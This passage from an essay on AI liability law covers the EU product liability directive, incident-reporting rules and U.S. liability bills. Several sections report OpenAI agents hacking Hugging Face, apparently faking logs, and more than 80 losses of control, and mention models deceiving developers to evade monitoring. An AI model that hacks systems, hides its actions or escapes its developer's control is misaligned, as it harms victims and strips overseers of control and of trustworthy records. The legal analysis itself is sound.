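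An expert who gets the robot's logs might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects, and that the raw sensor data looked normal, which would rule out an attack that jammed the sensors. That would give the family a reasonable initial case. But the stroller might have rolled into the robot because nobody had put the brake on. The manufacturer could also show that the same robot stops when the light is slightly different. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that often only the manufacturer has the logs, and conclude that the law should ease the burden on victims.

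Under the directive, a photograph and a witness might make the claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. If the manufacturer withheld the logs, the court would presume a defect. The family might not need the logs, because driving into a parked stroller looks like an obvious malfunction. Showing that the machine works in better light would then do little to help the manufacturer, since it could still be defective in worse light. Evidence that the stroller had rolled would help the manufacturer much more.

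The directive also lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. The manufacturer therefore couldn't reduce the baby's compensation on the grounds that vandals had put up stickers or the operator had skipped an update, although national law might let it recover money from the vandals or the operator. The baby's guardian would probably count as a third party in the baby's claim. But if the guardian claimed for the broken stroller, the payment could be reduced because the guardian had left the brake off.

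In the mould case, the tenant's carelessness would not reduce what the AI company owed her flatmate under the directive, though it could reduce the tenant's own compensation if she had been hurt. The company might argue that its assistant only gave information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether that exclusion, which mentions e-books and media files, also covers advice that software writes for one person.

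The duty to disclose covers evidence that the company has, so it may be of little help if the company never kept logs. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU has postponed that requirement along with the Act's other rules for such systems. Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death and injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes at all. A firm can't use the directive to claim for client records that its AI agent deletes.

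### How far national law has got

The 27 member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had prepared drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

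A delay in writing a directive into national law matters to victims because individuals generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Judges in a country that has missed the deadline must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't always read a new presumption into that law.

National versions of the directive may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain. The directive mostly forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed.

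### What developers have to report

Victims' claims bring out evidence one case at a time. Incident-reporting laws are meant to give governments information about dangerous events whether or not anyone sues. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident:

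- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The list's four categories don't separate misuse from failure. Stealing weights is an outsider's wrongdoing, while loss of control and deception are failures. Catastrophic risk can involve either, and the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. But harm counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The mould case would probably fit none of the four categories, even if the same advice put a dozen people in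 hospital in separate accidents.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They asked whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. Nobody was hurt, so only the category on deception could apply. That category also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and they thought this condition was the hardest to meet. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later evidence of faked logs makes deception easier to establish, but it doesn't show how much the risk of a catastrophe had grown.

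In August a state official told lawmakers that the attack, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Arnold and Llerena identify a circularity in these laws. A developer may have to investigate an event thoroughly before anyone can tell whether it involved deception or a greater risk of catastrophe, yet a report is meant to start that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been harmed. Current laws require little more than a date and a short summary, but Arnold and Llerena would also have reports include how the developer detected the event, how long it took to respond, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Those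 details would help with accountability as well as safety, because they are evidence of what the developer could have foreseen.

### California's dispute with OpenAI over the records

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded, Mission Local reports. They studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was careless.

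California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When he sued in November, he accused the company of obstructing his inquiry, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it responded to his subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms.

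In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office "to share information" and would continue to do so. The statement does not address the specific allegation. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and neither its technical report nor the independent one covers all of them.

No court has ruled on the allegation, and OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for some of the redactions. A full description of an attack could reveal a security flaw that another company hasn't fixed, and some documents may contain confidential legal advice. Those reasons would justify hiding parts of a document or giving it to the state in confidence, but not refusing to list the incidents.

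A judge can order OpenAI to produce the records. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors may also infer that evidence a party intentionally concealed or destroyed was unfavourable to that party. A victim in Europe would have an easier task under the new directive, because the court presumes the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence, even if nobody can prove the company meant to hide anything.

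## What the classification changes: damages, incentives and new law

Even with complete records, a jury has to assign each party a percentage of fault based on the evidence, and state law then determines how much each party owes. Suppose a household AI agent lights a stove and badly burns a visitor. The jury values her losses at $1 million. It assigns 70% of the fault to the user, who had switched off the requirement that the agent ask before heating anything, and 30% to the developer, who had let him do so with a single tap.

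### From percentages to payments

If the user can pay, the visitor recovers the full $1 million, with $700,000 from him and $300,000 from the developer. If he is insolvent, state law determines whether she or the developer bears his $700,000 share. In states where each defendant owes only its own share (*several liability*), she recovers $300,000. In states where she can collect the whole sum from either defendant (*joint and several liability*), the developer pays her $1 million and gets a worthless claim against the user for $700,000.

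Many states mix the two rules. In Illinois, a defendant with at least 25% of the fault can owe the whole sum, so this developer would owe all of it. Texas requires more than 50%, so the developer would normally owe only $300,000 there.

Suppose the stove burned the user himself. Some states would reduce his damages by 70%, leaving him $300,000. Many others bar claimants who bear more than half of the fault, so he would get nothing. In those states he would recover $500,000 if the jury put his share at 50% and nothing at 51%, although no jury can measure fault that finely. A developer therefore has most to gain from arguing misuse when the injured person is the user and the evidence is close. If the visitor is injured instead and liability is several, each additional point of fault assigned to the user saves the developer only $10,000.

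These percentages apply only to compensation, and not to punitive damages like those in *Benavides*.

### Which rule makes people careful

A liability rule also influences what people do before anything goes wrong. The economist Steven Shavell compared rules by this effect in the 1980s, using simple models of accidents. In the hypothetical example below, with amounts in thousands of dollars, an AI tool's errors sometimes cost a bystander 100. The user can check the tool's work for 1, and the developer can add a safeguard for 2.

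| Precautions | Cost of care | Risk of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| The user checks | 1 | 7% | 7 | 8 |
| The developer adds the safeguard | 2 | 4% | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 2% | 2 | 5 |

The total is lowest when both take care. Whether they do depends on who has to pay the bystander:

- If only the user is liable, the developer has no reason to spend anything. The user compares 10 with 8 and checks, and the total is 8.
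- If only the developer is liable, the user has no reason to check. The developer compares 10 with 6 and adds the safeguard, and the total is 6.
- If the developer is liable unless the user failed to check, the user checks, because that costs 1 and carelessness would cost him at least 4. The developer expects this, compares 7 with 4, and adds the safeguard. The total is 5.

An ordinary negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it left out the safeguard, also reduces the total to 5, but the user then pays for the accidents that still happen.

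The defence for user carelessness doesn't have to relieve the developer of all liability. A careless user who owed only half of the loss would still expect to pay at least 2, which is more than the cost of checking, so comparative fault can give users enough of an incentive to be careful.

### When users can't judge the risk or developers can't pay

The model assumes that everyone knows the risks and wants to minimise their own expected costs, that a court can tell who took care, and that whoever is liable can pay the damages. Users of AI often don't know the risks, because a wrong answer looks like a right one.

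Suppose 70% of users never check, whatever the law says, because they don't know they should. Under the complete defence, the developer owes nothing for accidents involving those users. Its expected cost per use is then 2.1 without the safeguard (30% of 7) and 2.6 with it (2 plus 30% of 2), so it leaves the safeguard out. The average total cost rises to 9.4, compared with 6 when the developer is liable for everything.

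If careless users owe half of the loss instead, the developer's expected cost is 5.6 without the safeguard and 4 with it, so the developer adds the safeguard and the total falls to 5.7. This supports the Montana court's refusal in *Lutz* to excuse a manufacturer because of a predictable mistake, but it also suggests the court didn't need to reduce Lutz's share of the fault to zero.

The other weak assumption is that developers can pay. When the user checks, the safeguard cuts the risk from 7% to 2%. A developer with only 30 to lose therefore saves 5% of 30, or 1.5, which is less than the safeguard costs. It will add the safeguard only if it has more than 40 to lose. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer that had to pay the full 100 would probably demand the safeguard or charge more without it. But the loss from a catastrophe could exceed the assets of any developer and its insurers.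 Shavell treated this as a reason for safety regulation alongside liability, because a regulator can require a precaution before anyone is hurt.

### Remedies for misuse and remedies for failure

The classification also affects who has to change their conduct. If people are misusing a system, the usual remedies are limits on access, monitoring and prosecution. A developer might check the identity of customers who want help with laboratory work, or suspend the accounts of users it catches writing fraudulent letters. If the system is failing, the remedies are testing, redesign and recall. For a chatbot on the developer's own servers, a recall can mean going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, because other people have copies.

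American proposals follow the same division. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats impersonation scams as misuse and recommends that Congress strengthen law enforcement against them. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed bills to address failures by AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write standards and guidelines for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

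When people mistake failure for misuse, they punish the wrong person and leave the fault in place, as prosecutors did with Horizon. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends bleach and descaler 1,000 times a month, and 950 of those answers go to people who asked in good faith. If the developer treats the problem as misuse and only bans the users who received the other 50, the assistant will keep giving the dangerous answer to the 95% who asked in good faith.

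The opposite mistake, treating misuse as a fault in the model, makes a system less useful without stopping the culprit. Suppose one in 10,000 letters that a chatbot writes to bank customers is fraudulent. A developer that blames the model might train it to refuse all such letters. The model would then refuse 9,999 honest requests for each fraudulent one, and the fraudster could still use another model or write the letter himself. The police would also have less reason to look for him if the fraud were blamed on the model.

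When a user has obtained something that a safeguard should have blocked, suspending the account is not enough, because the next user can get past the safeguard in the same way.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would write much of the line between misuse and failure into federal law. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, where it remained in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*.

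The bill treats AI systems as products, so OpenAI could not defeat a claim under it by calling ChatGPT a service. A developer would be strictly liable for harm from a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Proving that the user misused the system would not by itself clear the developer, because the dispute would be about whether the developer should have expected that kind of misuse.

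Victims could also sue over careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would make it hard for a developer to argue that a behavior fell outside the design because it was unintended. The victim would normally still have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. The bill also covers financial injury, which would help the office manager whose agent deleted her firm's client records.

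Under the bill, deployers include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Deployers are liable as if they were developers if they substantially modify a system, or if they cause the harm by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. A use that the developer intended is never misuse. If the developer hasn't specified an intended use, the court infers one from the market it targeted and how it distributed the system. This is a sensible rule for general-purpose models, because a developer couldn't leave its model's intended use unspecified and later call an ordinary use misuse.

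In the mould case, the tenant's honest mistake would probably not count as intentional misuse, so her flatmate could sue her only under state law. The hardware chain could ask the court to dismiss it from the federal claim if it had neither modified nor intentionally misused the assistant, and if the AI company was a party and could pay. If the AI company was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the chain could be liable in its place. That protects victims when the developer has no money. But the chain could be dismissed even if it had never tested the assistant, as long as the AI company was solvent, which gives deployers little reason to test.

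The rule on shared fault makes a developer and a deployer that both contributed to a harm "jointly and severally liable", but only for the part that each one's own conduct caused. These two provisions conflict. If the burned visitor's case came under this rule, the developer with 30% of the fault might owe either its $300,000 share or the full $1 million, depending on which provision the court followed.

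Durbin argues in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that letting victims sue will force companies to develop their products with safety in mind. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that Hawley's AI bills would set back American AI and the economy. The objection is weak against the claims over careless design, which a developer can defeat by taking reasonable care. It is stronger against strict liability, because the bill doesn't define a "defective condition" for that purpose and a careful developer could not easily predict what it would owe.

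Some states have considered similar bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would make deployers liable for intentional misuse contrary to the product's express warranty. The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026), as introduced, would make a developer liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

### Proposals to shield developers

The White House framework would move the line in the other direction. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The framework has no legal force, and Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, thinks Congress is unlikely to enact it unchanged.

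How much the shield would cover depends on whether "penalise" refers only to fines or also to damages. The framework would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, which arguably include negligence law. Kraus expects the shield to threaten state laws written for AI, such as Colorado's duty on developers to protect consumers from discrimination, and mentions California's AB 316 as another possible target. But AB 316 only removes a defence, so it is hard to see how it penalises anyone.

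The law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposal to the statutory defences of gun manufacturers. A 2005 federal law blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their products. It makes an exception for defective designs, but not when somebody fired the gun in committing a crime. If Congress copied that rule for AI, a developer could defeat a claim over a chatbot's broken safeguard by proving that the user committed a crime.

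Another law firm, Proskauer, contrasts the shield with Section 230, the law that protects online services from claims over other people's content. The White House's shield would suit OpenAI better because it depends on who broke the law rather than who wrote the text.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, already shields a defendant from liability if another person used its AI system in a way the law prohibits. Prohibited conduct includes deploying a system with intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. This protection applies only when the state's attorney general sues under this law, so it does not protect a developer from a victim's negligence claim. Most of the prohibitions also require intent, so a merely careless developer would not have violated them anyway.

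In Missouri, a House committee voted 10–0 for a bill that would leave existing law on misuse largely unchanged. According to the summary in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, misuse or wrongdoing by a user would not make a developer liable without proof of negligence or a design defect. Another, more loosely worded sentence makes the deployer or user responsible for any harm, even when they used the system as intended. The bill would also shield a negligent developer from punitive damages if it had followed the bill's standards. That protection could matter more than the clause on misuse, since punitive damages made up most of the award against Tesla in *Benavides*.

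### Two opposite rules for catastrophes

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and it was in a committee with a deadline of 24 April, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had a public safety plan and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprints a Wired report that OpenAI supported the bill.

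This shield would cover failures as well as misuse. A developer whose carelessness killed 99 people would face ordinary negligence claims, but one whose carelessness killed 100 would owe nothing. The reason may be that no company could survive liability for a disaster of that size, but a cap on damages would protect the company and still give it some reason to take care. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would also make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

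A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses almost the same threshold but reaches the opposite result. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Each developer in the chain could owe the full amount. The bill exempts deployers and users from this liability, although other laws would still apply to them. It would take effect in a state only if the legislature adopted it.

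The model bill has no defence for misuse. If a terrorist used a model to kill 100 people and a court accepted that the model had caused the deaths, the developer would be liable however carefully it had tried to stop him. Strict liability might still be worthwhile for a danger this large, because it would encourage developers to look for safeguards that no court would have known to require. But victims could recover only what the developer could pay, and the bill does not require developers to insure. For less extreme cases, a separate Future of Life Institute (2026) proposal would set each company's share of liability by its actual contribution to the harm, and would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

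### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

Several members of Congress proposed expanding liability for AI in the autumn of 2026. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A week later, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

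Other drafts would combine new federal duties with limits on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte to override state AI laws for three years. In September, senators were discussing a federal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that this draft would also override state AI laws. Victims would be worse off if a state law that let them sue were replaced by a duty that only the commerce secretary could enforce.

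### Is a shield for criminal misuse justified?

One argument for shielding developers of general-purpose tools from liability is that they can't tell a fraudster's letter from a bank's, so a developer that had to pay for every fraud would refuse many honest requests. Another is that the fraudster chose to commit the crime. He had the control and knowledge that make blame fair, and he could have avoided the harm simply by not committing it. If no affordable safeguard would have stopped him, making the developer pay would not prevent any fraud.

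Negligence law already protects the developer in that situation, because the developer took every reasonable precaution. Supporters of a shield can answer that this protection comes too late. Their answer is the strongest argument for a shield, and it is more about the cost of lawsuits than about who deserves to pay. A developer may spend years and millions of dollars proving that it was careful, and a small company may settle or close before then. The fifty states may also apply different standards to the same model.

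The case against a shield is that the developer's choices still matter when a criminal misuses the system. A malicious user in the accident model will not check anything, so the safeguard is the only precaution left. If the developer is liable, it spends 2 on the safeguard and the total expected cost falls from 10 to 6. With a complete shield, it saves that money and the total stays at 10. A shield would also deprive the victim of the only defendant likely to have money, since criminals are often insolvent or impossible to find.

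Under a broad liability shield, Elizabeth Mall, whom the Florida State University gunman injured, might lose her claim against OpenAI because he broke the law. The Raines could continue with theirs because Adam's death did not involve a third party's crime. People who had never used ChatGPT would then have less protection than its users, even though they had not agreed to its terms and had no chance to check its answers.

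Congress could reduce the cost of lawsuits without removing developers' incentive to build safeguards. For example, it could let a judge dismiss a claim early if the developer disclosed its test results and showed that it had taken reasonable precautions against that kind of crime. A developer that had ignored a known weakness would still face a jury.
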